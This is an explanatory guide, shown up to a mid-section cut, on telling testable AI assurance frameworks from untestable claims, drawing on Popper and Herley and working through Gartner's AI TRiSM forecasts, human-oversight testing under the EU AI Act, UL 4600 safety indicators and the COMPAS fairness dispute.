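# How to tell a testable AI assurance framework from untestable jargon

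## What assurance frameworks are and what it means to test one

AI assurance is the work of establishing, and showing to others, that an AI system or the organisation running it has stated properties. For example, the work might show that a CV-screening program treats men and women alike, or that a hospital keeps a record of what its diagnostic software recommended. An assurance framework is a published set of concepts, requirements, questions or scores that guides this work.

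The term "assurance" comes from accountancy, where an audit checks a company's statements against the activities they describe, and an assurance engagement also examines the processes behind the records. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use "audit" only for a check on what a system does, mostly after deployment and with some intent to find fault. They use "assurance" for work that continues through the system's whole life, covers how people built it as well as how it behaves, and tries to improve it. Others use the terms more loosely, though the choice of label matters little. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists bias audits and compliance audits among assurance techniques, along with risk assessments and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification).

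A more important difference between definitions is whether they include a good outcome. The UK government defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for federal agencies, uses a definition in which assurance is a process for managing risk so that a system "operates effectively to the benefit of its stakeholders". Taken literally, this makes benefit part of what assurance means, so nobody can ask whether assurance benefits anyone. We can still ask that question if we define assurance in terms of stated properties.

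### Who publishes frameworks, and who relies on them

Government departments, defence ministries, standards bodies, consultancies and academics all publish assurance frameworks. By mid-2023, Ward and colleagues had found about 50 documents that contained an assurance scheme. They merged the concepts in the ten broadest into 11 categories and 66 more specific needs. "Transparent" appeared under at least six of the categories.

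Many more organisations sell assurance than write frameworks for it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the British market had more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, and suggests it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Firms independent of the developer make up a fairly small part of this market. The large accountancy firms also sell assurance. Deloitte expanded its AI controls and assurance services in August 2026, according to Umesh's *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use* (2026).

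Most buyers are organisations that develop or deploy AI but have no team of their own to check it. For some of them, assurance is becoming an obligation. The EU's AI Act provides for a conformity assessment of high-risk systems, which either the provider or a third party may carry out (Bareis, 2024, *The trustification of AI*). In the United States, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals. A White House accord with AI developers also involves outside assessments. Desai (2026), whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, criticises the accord in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*.

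Procurement officers use the results of assurance frameworks to pick suppliers, regulators use them to decide whether companies have complied, and ministries use them to decide whether to put systems into service. If a framework cannot separate good systems from bad ones, they are basing these decisions only on paperwork.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude toward a thing, an expectation of how it will perform, while trustworthiness is a quality of the thing that gives people sufficient reason for that attitude. Bareis draws roughly this distinction, which is easy to lose sight of because writers on AI policy often use "trust in AI" and "trustworthy AI" as synonyms.

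Whether people trust a system is separate from whether it is trustworthy. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, mention the program that Amazon used to sift the CVs of managerial applicants, which turned out to be biased against women. A manager who relied on such a program before anyone found the bias would have trusted something untrustworthy. If engineers then repaired it and careful tests showed the bias was gone, the program would be trustworthy, at least in that respect, but recruiters who remembered the scandal might still distrust it and ignore its rankings.

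Showing that users trust a system takes different evidence from showing that it deserves their trust. A survey of user confidence measures only trust, and a vendor could raise the figure with a badge and a well-designed report without changing the system. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argues that assurance can increase confidence in AI and so support adoption. This is a claim about trust, and more confidence would be a bad outcome if the system were bad.

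Some philosophers think the word "trustworthy" does not apply to machines. Bareis quotes Karen Jones's remark that an old car is reliable rather than trustworthy, since one can trust only things that have wills. Testers can mostly set this dispute aside if a framework's publisher names the properties it means by "trustworthy". Reliability is a good model. Engineers define it as the probability that an item performs its required function under given conditions for a stated time, which anyone can check by running enough items under those conditions and timing them.

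### Requirements, measurements and empirical claims

Frameworks mix requirements, measurements and empirical claims, often within a paragraph. "Keep a log of the system's decisions" is a requirement. A rating on a scale is a measurement. For example, assessors using Kim and colleagues' framework rate each aspect of a system's development and results as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading, then combine the ratings into one grade for the whole system. "Organisations that use this framework have fewer incidents" is an empirical claim, a statement about the world that is either true or false.

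Requirements, ratings and claims about incidents each need a different check. Checking a requirement means finding out whether a given company has met it. Whether a company kept a log from March to June, for example, is a factual question and usually easy to answer. Checking a rating means finding out whether another assessor would have given the same one, and whether it tracks the quality named on the scale. Checking the claim about incidents means comparing organisations that use the framework with similar ones that do not. Evidence of one kind can't replace evidence of another. A complete set of logs shows that the company followed the instruction, but not whether keeping logs prevents incidents.

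### Falsifiability

The usual test of whether a claim is open to evidence comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, when he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler could have explained anything. Under the theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child both feel inferior. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt the rescue. Popper decided that this ability to explain every case, which Adler's admirers considered the theory's great strength, was its weakness.

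Popper contrasted it with Einstein's prediction that stars close to the sun would appear slightly shifted outwards during an eclipse. Astronomers could photograph the stars and measure the shift. If there had been no shift, the theory would have been refuted. A claim is falsifiable if one can say in advance what observation would show it to be wrong. Popper thought testability came in degrees, with a theory being more testable the more it rules out. He also described how people avoid refutation. They can predict so vaguely that hardly anything could count as failure, which he called a soothsayer's trick, or they can reinterpret the theory after a bad result.

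An assurance claim can be untestable because it fits every outcome or because its defenders explain away failures afterwards. For example, a consultant who holds that mature organisations handle AI incidents well might call a client with few incidents mature because its controls work, and a client with many mature because its staff detect and report them. Every client then confirms the theory. Or a certified company might suffer a serious failure, and the certifier might explain that the company must have let its practices slip since the audit. That may be true, but unless the certifier said beforehand what sort of failure would count against the certificate, it can explain away any failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* quotes him as saying that the criteria of refutation "have to be laid down beforehand".

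Falsification is simple in logic but not in practice, since an observation that contradicts a claim may come from a faulty instrument or a biased observer. Most claims about assurance are also claims about rates, so one incident at one organisation does not refute "fewer incidents". Refuting it requires a definition of an incident, a period, a comparison group, and a difference small enough to count as failure. People also have to agree at some point to accept an observation. Popper compared this to a jury reaching a verdict (*Karl Popper*), and a jury can be wrong. In AI assurance, the assessors make this decision, and one can measure whether they agree with one another.

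"Untestable" also does not mean "false" or "worthless". Popper thought that Freud and Adler had seen some important things correctly, but he objected that their clinical observations could not confirm their theories.

### The objection that a norm is neither true nor false

A defender of frameworks might object that "keep a log" is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so calling it unfalsifiable is no more a criticism than it would be of a recipe. It can still be useful. The UK government describes technical standards as agreed ways of doing things that give everyone shared and reliable expectations, and says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". It also values assurance as a process for making and assessing "verifiable claims to which organisations can be held accountable". Even without a study showing that logs reduce harm, a buyer and a supplier who work from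 the same list know which documents to exchange, and a regulator can point to a missing log.

The objection is right about requirements, but it does not cover the reasons people give for adopting them. Publishers recommend a framework on the grounds that it will reduce harm, expose weak systems or make suppliers comparable. Those are claims about what happens when organisations follow it. Even the benefit of coordination is empirical, because two suppliers may follow the same text and still hand over evidence that no buyer can compare.

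A curriculum, like an assurance framework, is a norm and so neither true nor false, but researchers still test whether pupils learn more under it. The US Department of Education's research institute runs a What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews the quality of evaluations of teaching methods. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) take education as one of their models in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, which reviews 37 publications reporting evaluations of 27 tools for responsible AI, a category that includes checklists, documentation templates and audit procedures. Most of the evaluations examined whether people found the tool usable, typically through small qualitative studies in a lab. Few tested whether it was effective, which the study defines as the extent to which using the tool causes the desired outcome in a given setting. For a template that documents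 datasets, one such outcome would be less misuse of data. Berman and colleagues concede that good measures may not exist yet for many goals, including fairness.

A larger review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It examined more than 220 tools, and according to Kim and colleagues, about two-thirds of them lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. Some of those tools may still work very well despite the missing evidence.

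Kim and colleagues rely on the premise that good process leads to good systems, and acknowledge that proving it would take long studies across several domains. They write that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years, in which researchers would apply the framework, help the organisation fix the problems it finds, and check whether the system improves more than it would have under another approach. They instead tried the framework on two systems, interviewing 11 people, and then asked six experts for their views after a ten-minute presentation. One of the two systems, a tool for tagging business documents, was already out of service, so that pilot could show which problems the framework finds but not whether using it improves a system.

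### Is "trustworthy AI" an empty term?

Some critics think the word "trustworthy" is a more fundamental problem than the missing studies. Bareis argues that "trustworthy AI" in EU documents "lacks semantic quality". He finds no definition of trust anywhere in the EU's regulatory framework, and thinks it slightly circular to count AI as trustworthy because the EU has regulated it.

Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that the vagueness of "trustworthy AI" in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines was useful, even necessary, because a precise term would have split the coalition of lawyers, ethicists and industry that supported it. They call the term an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's name for a word whose meaning people keep open so that groups with different aims can rally behind it. "Sustainability", for example, unites people who want greener growth with people who want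 less growth. But they argue that the vagueness also let industry fill in the meaning. They point to an assessment list with questions such as "Did you assess the type and scope of data in your data sets?", which only a company's own managers could answer. Their evidence is a close reading of the guidelines and the accompanying policy recommendations, so it shows how the term worked in those documents but not how companies later behaved.

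Others argue instead that the term was perfectly clear at first and lost its meaning as it spread. The 2019 guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and break the ethical part down into seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. Later users adopted the phrase without its definition. Neither the G20's statement of the same year nor a US executive order with the phrase in its title defines it.

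The two camps disagree less than it appears. The guidelines define "trustworthy AI" by listing what to examine, but they do not specify what result would disqualify a system, and Stamboliev and Christiaens note that the guidelines leave the application to the people involved in each case. "Lawful" comes closest to a testable condition, since a court can find a breach. "Transparent" cannot be tested until somebody specifies what must be disclosed, to whom, and how to tell whether they understood it. The phrase "trustworthy AI" on a cover therefore does not show whether a framework is testable. To find out, a reader has to locate the publisher's definition and check whether any system could fail it.

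### Four steps and four verdicts

Whether nobody has tested a claim and whether anybody could are separate matters, and they call for different remedies: a study in one case, a rewritten sentence in the other. A verdict therefore goes to a particular claim, and one framework may collect several different verdicts. The procedure is:

1. List the framework's claims, and write beside each what would show it to be wrong.
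2. Check that its terms have measurements attached.
3. Check that assessors who see the same evidence reach the same rating more often than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa is the usual statistic).
4. Check that the ratings forecast some later outcome that did not go into them, then give each claim one of these verdicts:
   - Supported: assessors can carry out Kim and colleagues' procedure in both a private company and a public agency, because the team did so.
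   - Contradicted: a publisher who says that frameworks all use assurance terms in the same sense is wrong, since Ward and colleagues found numerous definitions that clashed.
   - Testable but untested: using Kim and colleagues' framework makes AI systems better over time, which is what their proposed randomised study would examine.
   - Untestable as written: a team's planning is "Industry-Leading" and not merely "Intermediate", where Kim and colleagues' sample descriptions differ only in that the lower level leaves "some room for improvement", for example by asking additional people, and there is always somebody else to ask.

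## Listing a framework's claims and what would prove each one wrong

Work from the framework's own text and from anything its publisher puts out to recommend it, since the boldest claims may be in a press release. Then:

1. Copy out, word for word, every sentence that says the framework does something, such as cutting incidents or showing which suppliers are safe. Skip bare instructions ("keep a log") but keep the reasons given for them.
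2. Note where and when the publisher made each claim.
3. Split any sentence that promises several results into separate claims.
4. For each claim, name the population (which organisations or systems), the outcome and its unit, the comparison (better than whom, or than when) and the date.
5. Write down the observation that would refute the claim. If there isn't one, write down which part is missing.

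### Gartner's 50% forecast

Gartner, a US technology research and advisory company, promotes AI TRiSM, short for trust, risk and security management. The label covers practices and software for explaining what AI models do, monitoring them in use and protecting them from attack. At a London conference in September 2023, Gartner (2023) forecast that by 2026 organisations that "operationalise" AI transparency, trust and security would see their models achieve "a 50% improvement in terms of adoption, business goals and user acceptance".

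With a number and a date, this looks testable. The trouble starts when one tries to fill in step 4.

The claim's population is unclear because Gartner's press release does not define "operationalise". The release recommends five actions, including an inventory of the AI in use, a staff education campaign and security measures against adversarial attacks. A company that did the first two but skipped the security measures might or might not count. Who counts may also have changed since then. Gartner's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)* describes the market as "four layers of technical capabilities", and a scorer who used that description would probably exclude a company that relied on training and committees.

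Gartner gives a single figure, 50%, for three outcomes: adoption, business goals and user acceptance. This could mean that each improves by 50%, or that they average 50%, in which case a large rise in adoption could hide a fall in user acceptance. Gartner also gives no unit, and business goals have no obvious one. For adoption, the figure could be in per cent or percentage points. If 40% of a company's staff use its AI tools, a 50% improvement would raise that to 60% on the first reading and 90% on the second. A company where 70% of staff already use them can't improve by 50% on either reading.

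The claim's most serious flaw is that it doesn't specify a comparison. Gartner may have meant 50% better than the same organisation in 2023, or than other organisations in 2026. These are very different, because AI use was rising almost everywhere. Less than three weeks later, Gartner (2023) forecast that over 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026, up from under 5% early in 2023. If that forecast was even half right, many companies that didn't use TRiSM would have seen adoption rise by far more than 50%.

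Even the date is ambiguous. "By 2026" could mean before the year began or before it ends, so the deadline either passed almost a year ago or is still a few weeks away.

The forecast is therefore untestable as written. Gartner's paying clients may have a fuller version with definitions, but journalists repeated the public version, and Tech Monitor notes that suppliers often use analysts' predictions to justify their product strategies.

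The wording also changed as the forecast was repeated. An earlier article by Gartner analyst Litan, *What It Takes to Make AI Safe and Effective*, forecast "a 50% result improvement". ITPro's *Gartner urges CISOs to adopt new forms of trust and risk management* said that firms "could reap up to a 50% advantage". A 10% improvement would contradict Gartner's sentence but not ITPro's, which is compatible even with no improvement. Gartner also used "up to" in its October release, which said that TRiSM controls would improve decisions by "eliminating up to 80% of faulty and illegitimate information". Only a result above 80%, which would be better than promised, could contradict that claim.

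Other Gartner forecasts come closer to being testable. A survey could have disproved the one about generative AI, though "have used" is easy to satisfy. D'Hoinne (2025), in *Predicts 2026*, forecast that by 2028 organisations that skip "preproduction offensive testing" (attacking their own systems before release) will face twice as many cybersecurity incidents. This forecast has a population, a unit, a date and an implied comparison with organisations that do test. It mainly lacks a definition of an incident. According to Consumer Goods Technology's *Gartner Reveals Top Strategic AI Predictions 2026 and Beyond*, Gartner also expects "death by AI" legal claims to exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026 "due to insufficient AI risk guardrails". Step 3 splits this into a claim about the count and a claim about the cause. Court records could settle the count if the category were defined, but the cause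 would need a separate investigation.

### Has anyone scored it?

No one, including Gartner, appears to have published an assessment of whether the 50% forecast came true. The closest evidence is a survey of 360 respondents, in which Gartner (2025) found that organisations that regularly assess their AI systems were over three times more likely to report high value from generative AI. The survey compared organisations at one point in time and did not measure how much any of them had improved since 2023.

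Public scoring is feasible, because other forecasters do it. Analysts at SiliconANGLE (2025) predicted that technology spending would grow by 5% in 2025. Expected growth fell to about 3.4%, and they gave themselves a C. Because they published the numbers, readers can judge that grade for themselves. The research firm Forrester reviews its predictions every year, but its *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* lists only "some of" the hits and misses, which is weaker than a full list because the firm chooses which to show. When Tech Monitor looked into how analysts arrive at their predictions, Gartner pointed to its "rigorous" peer review. Peer review may improve a forecast before publication, but it can't establish whether the forecast came true. Greg Morley, chief information officer of United Living, told Tech Monitor that he would subscribe to an independent review of the big firms'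 predictions.

### A version that could be scored

Rewriting the forecast means making choices that Gartner left open, including how to measure the outcome. The share of AI projects that reach production is a better measure than "adoption, business goals and user acceptance", because it can at least be counted. In a survey of organisations in the US, the UK and Germany, Gartner (2022) found that those that actively managed AI risk, privacy and security moved more of their AI projects from proof of concept into production. Gartner does not say that its forecast rests on this survey.

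| Part of the claim | Gartner's wording | A version that could be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Organisations that "operationalise" AI transparency, trust and security | Companies with over 250 staff that, on 1 January 2024, had a complete inventory of their AI systems, monthly monitoring of every model in production and a record of security tests before each release |
| Outcome | "50% improvement" in three things | Share of AI projects started in 2024 that reach production |
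| Comparison | None | Companies with none of the three practices, matched by industry, size and the share of their 2022 and 2023 projects that reached production |
| Date | "By 2026" | 31 December 2026 |
| Refuted if | Not stated | The first group's share is less than 1.5 times the second group's, by more than sampling error |

Suppose that 30% of projects in the comparison group reach production. The forecast then requires 45% among companies with the three practices. If researchers found 36%, the ratio would be 1.2. Assuming 1,000 independent projects in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be about 1.06 to 1.36. That excludes 1.5, so the result would contradict the forecast, but it would be consistent with the weaker claim that these companies do somewhat better. The two claims therefore need separate lines on the list.

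Gartner could object that it never meant these three practices or this outcome. That would be fair, and useful if Gartner supplied the definitions it did intend. The rewritten version comes too late to be a real forecast, but researchers could still score it from company records if they fixed the definitions before looking at the results, so its verdict is "testable but untested". Even a good score would not show that the practices caused the difference, since companies that keep inventories may be better run in general.

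### "Without X you are insecure"

Assurance publications contain warnings as well as promises. Gartner warned in its September release that "without a robust AI TRiSM programme, AI models can work against the business". Cormac Herley explained why observation cannot refute such warnings in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2016).

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out that a breach shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because one that has never been breached may just not have been breached yet. Let S be the set of systems that will never be breached and X the set of systems that use some measure, such as long passwords. "Long passwords are necessary for security" means that every system in S is also in X, or S ⊆ X. Refuting this takes a system in S but outside X, meaning one with a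 short password that will never be breached. Nobody can observe that a system belongs to S, so nobody can produce the counterexample. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim because a breach could still happen.

A single breach of a system with a long password refutes the reverse claim, that long passwords are *sufficient* (X ⊆ S). Evidence can therefore refute a claim that a measure is enough, but never a claim that it is needed, so anyone who has seen a measure work can call it essential without risk of contradiction.

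Weakening a claim from "this measure is necessary" to "this measure improves security" may still leave it untestable. Suppose that users and non-users of the measure suffer equally many breaches. Someone defending the claim can reply that the measure is a backup, which matters only when other protections fail, just as lifeboats matter only when a ship sinks. They can also reply that the attack is rare. If it hits one user in a million each year, a study would need to follow millions of people for several years to detect any benefit. Both replies may be correct, but if no result would persuade the person that the measure does nothing, the claim is untestable.

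According to Herley, security advice can therefore only pile up, since new attacks give people reasons to add measures but no observation could justify dropping one. Following the usual advice for 100 accounts, with a different 40-bit password for each, would take as much memorising as the first 1,362 places of π. Long assurance checklists risk growing in the same way, and a company that can't afford every item has no evidence about which to do first. Herley concludes that nobody gets feedback on whether the measures work, not that they are worthless.

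A publisher has several ways to say something refutable instead:

- **Claim sufficiency.** "Chatbots that pass this test do not reveal customers' records" is wrong as soon as one of them does.
- **Set a time limit.** "Any company without an AI inventory will have a reportable incident within three years" is wrong if one such company gets through the three years. It is almost certainly false, which may be why nobody writes it.
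- **Compare rates under stated conditions.** This is Herley's own repair: say when the measure ought to make a visible difference, so that finding none counts against it. For lifeboats, the condition is that the ship sinks. For a filter meant to stop attackers from manipulating a chatbot, it might be at least 100 recorded attempts a month.

D'Hoinne's forecast about offensive testing is nearly of the last kind. Companies that test may also notice more of their incidents, so a scorer would have to adjust for that, for example by counting only incidents that outsiders reported.

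Herley's problem is less severe for much of AI assurance than for computer security. It arises because breaches are rare, lie in the future and depend on what attackers decide to do. If a CV-screening program treats women worse, it does so every day without any attacker, and a tester can measure the difference this week. Anyone with a copy of a model can also check a warning that, without regular retraining, its error rate will rise by more than five percentage points in a year.

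### Escape routes

Some wording protects a claim from bad results. Gartner introduces its 2024 technology trends, AI TRiSM among them, by saying that "when properly implemented, these top strategic tech trends can deliver benefits". If a client reports no benefits, a defender can reply that the client did not implement the trend properly, or that "can" means only that benefits are possible. In its 2022 list, Gartner went further by praising another trend, applied observability, on the condition that organisations had "executed successfully", which is nearly circular because the condition already includes success.

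Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, use "no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge" as an example of a claim that no evidence can refute. Every Scotsman who doesn't take sugar confirms it, and one who does doesn't count as a true Scotsman. They add that having to say what evidence would refute a vague claim forces people to clarify it.

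Consultants also often describe governance as work that never ends. Litan, for example, says that AI TRiSM "must be a continuous effort, not a one-off exercise" because threats keep changing. That reason is sensible, but the claim can also excuse a lack of results. A client who asks after two years why nothing has improved can be told that the work is never finished. Setting a deadline for a specific result, such as eighteen months in, prevents this even if the programme continues indefinitely.

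Defenders of a framework can also blame its failure on the client's lack of commitment. In Campus Technology's *Majority of Enterprises will Deploy AI Apps or APIs in Production Environments*, the Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran says that organisations that "do not consistently manage AI risks" are "exponentially inclined to experience adverse outcomes". This is a warning, not an excuse for a failure, and part of it is testable, since one could compare rates of project failure. But "exponentially" is not quantified, and after a failure it is easy to claim that the client did not manage risks "consistently". An investigator can nearly always find a skipped meeting or a postponed review after a breach, while nobody looks for the similar lapses at companies that had no breach.

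The least visible way to protect a framework from being proved wrong is to define the outcome as compliance with the framework. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) reports that companies using software platforms to govern their AI were 3.4 times likelier than others to reach "high effectiveness in AI governance". These platforms keep an inventory of AI systems, enforce policies automatically and collect evidence for auditors. Gartner does not say in the release how it measured effectiveness. If organisations scored highly for having those same things, the finding shows only that companies using the software have what it provides. Herley describes the same problem with passwords. Longer passwords can be proved more secure if security is defined as resistance to guessing, but the proof no longer shows whether accounts get broken into.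 A reader can check for this by removing from the outcome everything the framework tells organisations to do and seeing what is left. Fewer wrongful rejections of job applicants would remain, but "more mature governance" probably would not.

### When a hedge is honest

Every useful claim has conditions, so qualifying a framework's claims isn't necessarily evasive. Antibiotics work if the patient finishes the course, and a smoke alarm works if it has a battery. A framework shouldn't be expected to work for companies that follow only half of it, and a publisher who drops every qualification will claim too much.

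A condition is a limit of scope if someone can check it without knowing how things turned out, and an escape route if they can't. For example, someone can check for a battery before there is any fire. To test "properly implemented", a reader could give an assessor the records of, say, 40 companies up to the day they finished adopting the framework, hide what happened afterwards, and ask which of them implemented it properly. If the assessor can't sort the companies using the publisher's criteria without asking which ones had incidents, the phrase is an escape route. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker", one of Herley's examples, fails this check because people usually judge an attacker's motivation by whether the attack succeeded.

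An honest condition can still make a claim much less useful. If only three of the 40 companies qualify, the claim may be true but tell an ordinary buyer very little. A publisher should report results for every company that tried the framework, as well as for those that completed it. Medical researchers similarly count all patients assigned to a drug, including those who stopped taking it, because patients who keep taking their pills tend to differ from the rest in other ways.

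Readers should also try rewriting a claim before calling it untestable, because some claims that seem untestable only need a more ingenious test. Herley and van Oorschot point out that Popper once wrote that Darwinism was "not a testable scientific theory", and later recanted. If a fair rewrite exists, the list should include both versions, each with its own verdict, and the reader should ask the publisher which one it meant.

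## Checking that each term is tied to a measurement

A claim can name its population, comparison and date and still be untestable, because nobody has said how to measure its main word. For example, "by 2028, hospitals that adopt this framework will have more trustworthy diagnostic software than similar hospitals that don't" fails on "trustworthy". Operationalising a term means tying it to a stated measurement:

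1. Copy out the term, with any definition the publisher gives.
2. Name a quantity that someone can count or time, and its unit.
3. Name the source of evidence, meaning the records or test that will supply the figure and who will collect it.
4. Set a threshold that separates a pass from a fail.
5. State what happens if the system misses the threshold.

A claim is testable without step 5, but then a failed test need not change anything.

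### Working through "effective human oversight"

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its outputs, stop it, and "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. Article 14 does not specify what share of the system's errors they should catch.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an office could meet every item on the list without catching any errors. Alternatively, researchers could observe overseers at work and record whether they spot wrong outputs. This measures what matters, but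 it takes money and expertise, and may need repeating when the system or the staff change.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide applications for housing benefit, and caseworkers review each decision before it goes out. The city claims that this is effective human oversight, which it measures by the share of wrong decisions that caseworkers catch. To test this, an outside assessor plants 200 wrong decisions among 1,800 correct ones over a month, without telling the caseworkers which are which. The city states beforehand that caseworkers must catch at least 90% of the planted errors. If they don't, a second caseworker will check every decision until the office passes a new test.

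The caseworkers catch 150, or 75%. Since the 200 errors are only a sample, the assessor calculates a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 0.06, which gives a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%. The whole interval is below 90%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The evidence contradicts the city's claim, and the assessor begins the second check.

A much smaller test might have been inconclusive. If the assessor had planted 20 errors and the caseworkers had caught 17, the rate would have been 85%, but the interval would have run from roughly 64% to 95%, so the true rate could have been on either side of the threshold.

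The catch rate is also not enough by itself, since a caseworker who rejected every decision would catch all 200 errors. The city should therefore limit the share of correct decisions that caseworkers overturn, say to 5%, or 90 of the 1,800. Spotting an error also doesn't help an applicant if the wrong letter still goes out. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar, error detection works only if errors are detectable, overseers can identify them and the available interventions are effective. The assessor should therefore check how many of the 150 caught errors the city corrected.

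Even then, the result covers only errors like the planted ones. One decision in ten was wrong during the test, and caseworkers may pay less attention in their normal work, where only one in a thousand is wrong. The test also suits AI agents less well, because they carry out long series of actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise agents while they work. To test that kind of supervision, an assessor would have to plant faulty steps in the middle of tasks.

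Suppose the city had promised effective human oversight without a measure. If caseworkers caught 150 errors, the city could cite that number. If they caught 20, it could cite their training, and if they caught none, it could say that a person approved every decision. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and that people can defend any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. The promise is untestable in this form, although the city's version with a measure can be tested in only a month.

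National policies are often unclear about what human intervention requires. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) reviews ten policy documents from five countries and finds the requirements in Australia, Canada and Japan "somewhat vague". The documents don't specify whether a person must approve every action or only watch and step in when necessary. The answer affects what to measure. If people approve decisions, the measure would be the share of errors they catch, but if they watch a running system, it might be how many seconds they take to stop it.

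### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, is a published example of linking claims to measurements that can contradict them. Its third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Under the standard, a manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument that its product is safe for a given use in a given environment. The main claim, that the vehicle is safe, rests on narrower claims, such as that its cameras detect pedestrians well enough, and the narrowest claims rest on evidence.

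The manufacturer then attaches safety performance indicators to claims in the tree. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim "has been falsified". In their example, a camera's 1% miss rate for objects is not an indicator until someone works out how good the camera has to be, given the vehicle's other sensors and where it drives. A measure of how smoothly the car corners may matter to passengers, but it is not an indicator if no safety claim depends on it.

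When a claim is about a rate, the threshold helps show how many bad events are too many. In Koopman and Kane's example, a manufacturer allows for one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that keeps to this rate would have three incidents in 300 million kilometres on average, and eight or more only about 1% of the time. Eight incidents over that distance would therefore be a reason to abandon the claim, though a single incident would not.

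*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 does not accept indicators based only on past harm. Vehicle manufacturers also need indicators that warn of danger before a crash, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. When an indicator is violated, the manufacturer has to find the cause and respond, which might mean correcting the safety case, updating the software, making the vehicles drive more slowly or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

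The standard gives manufacturers limited freedom over what to measure. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the draft that went to a vote required any claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough to be supported by at least the rates of missed objects and of "ghost" objects that aren't there. The housing office needs the same two measures, the rates of missed errors and false alarms.

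An indicator can refute a claim but cannot establish it. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim may be false while its indicator still looks fine, for instance if the camera fails in a way that nobody thought to measure. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a crash happens and no indicator lower in the tree gave a warning, the manufacturer knows its set of indicators has a gap. This design is sensible, but it is not evidence that fleets using indicators crash less.

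### Precise numbers that measure the wrong thing

Even a term with a unit, a source of evidence and a threshold can have the wrong measure. The best-known example is "fair", which has several reasonable measures that conflict.

COMPAS is a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica concluded that it was biased against black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, it rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, since similar shares of the black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

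Both were right about the data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict follows from arithmetic when the groups reoffend at different rates. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of its high-risk members who reoffend, FNR the share of its reoffenders whom the tool rates as low-risk, and FPR the share of its non-reoffenders whom the tool rates as high-risk. Then:

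FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but p differs, FPR must also differ. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that in each group a tool flags 65% of those who will reoffend, and that 65% of those it flags do reoffend. Of 1,000 black defendants, 510 reoffend and the tool flags about 332 of them. Since these are 65% of everyone it flags, it must flag 510 people, about 178 of them wrongly. That is 36% of the 490 who do not reoffend. The same calculation for white defendants gives 22%.

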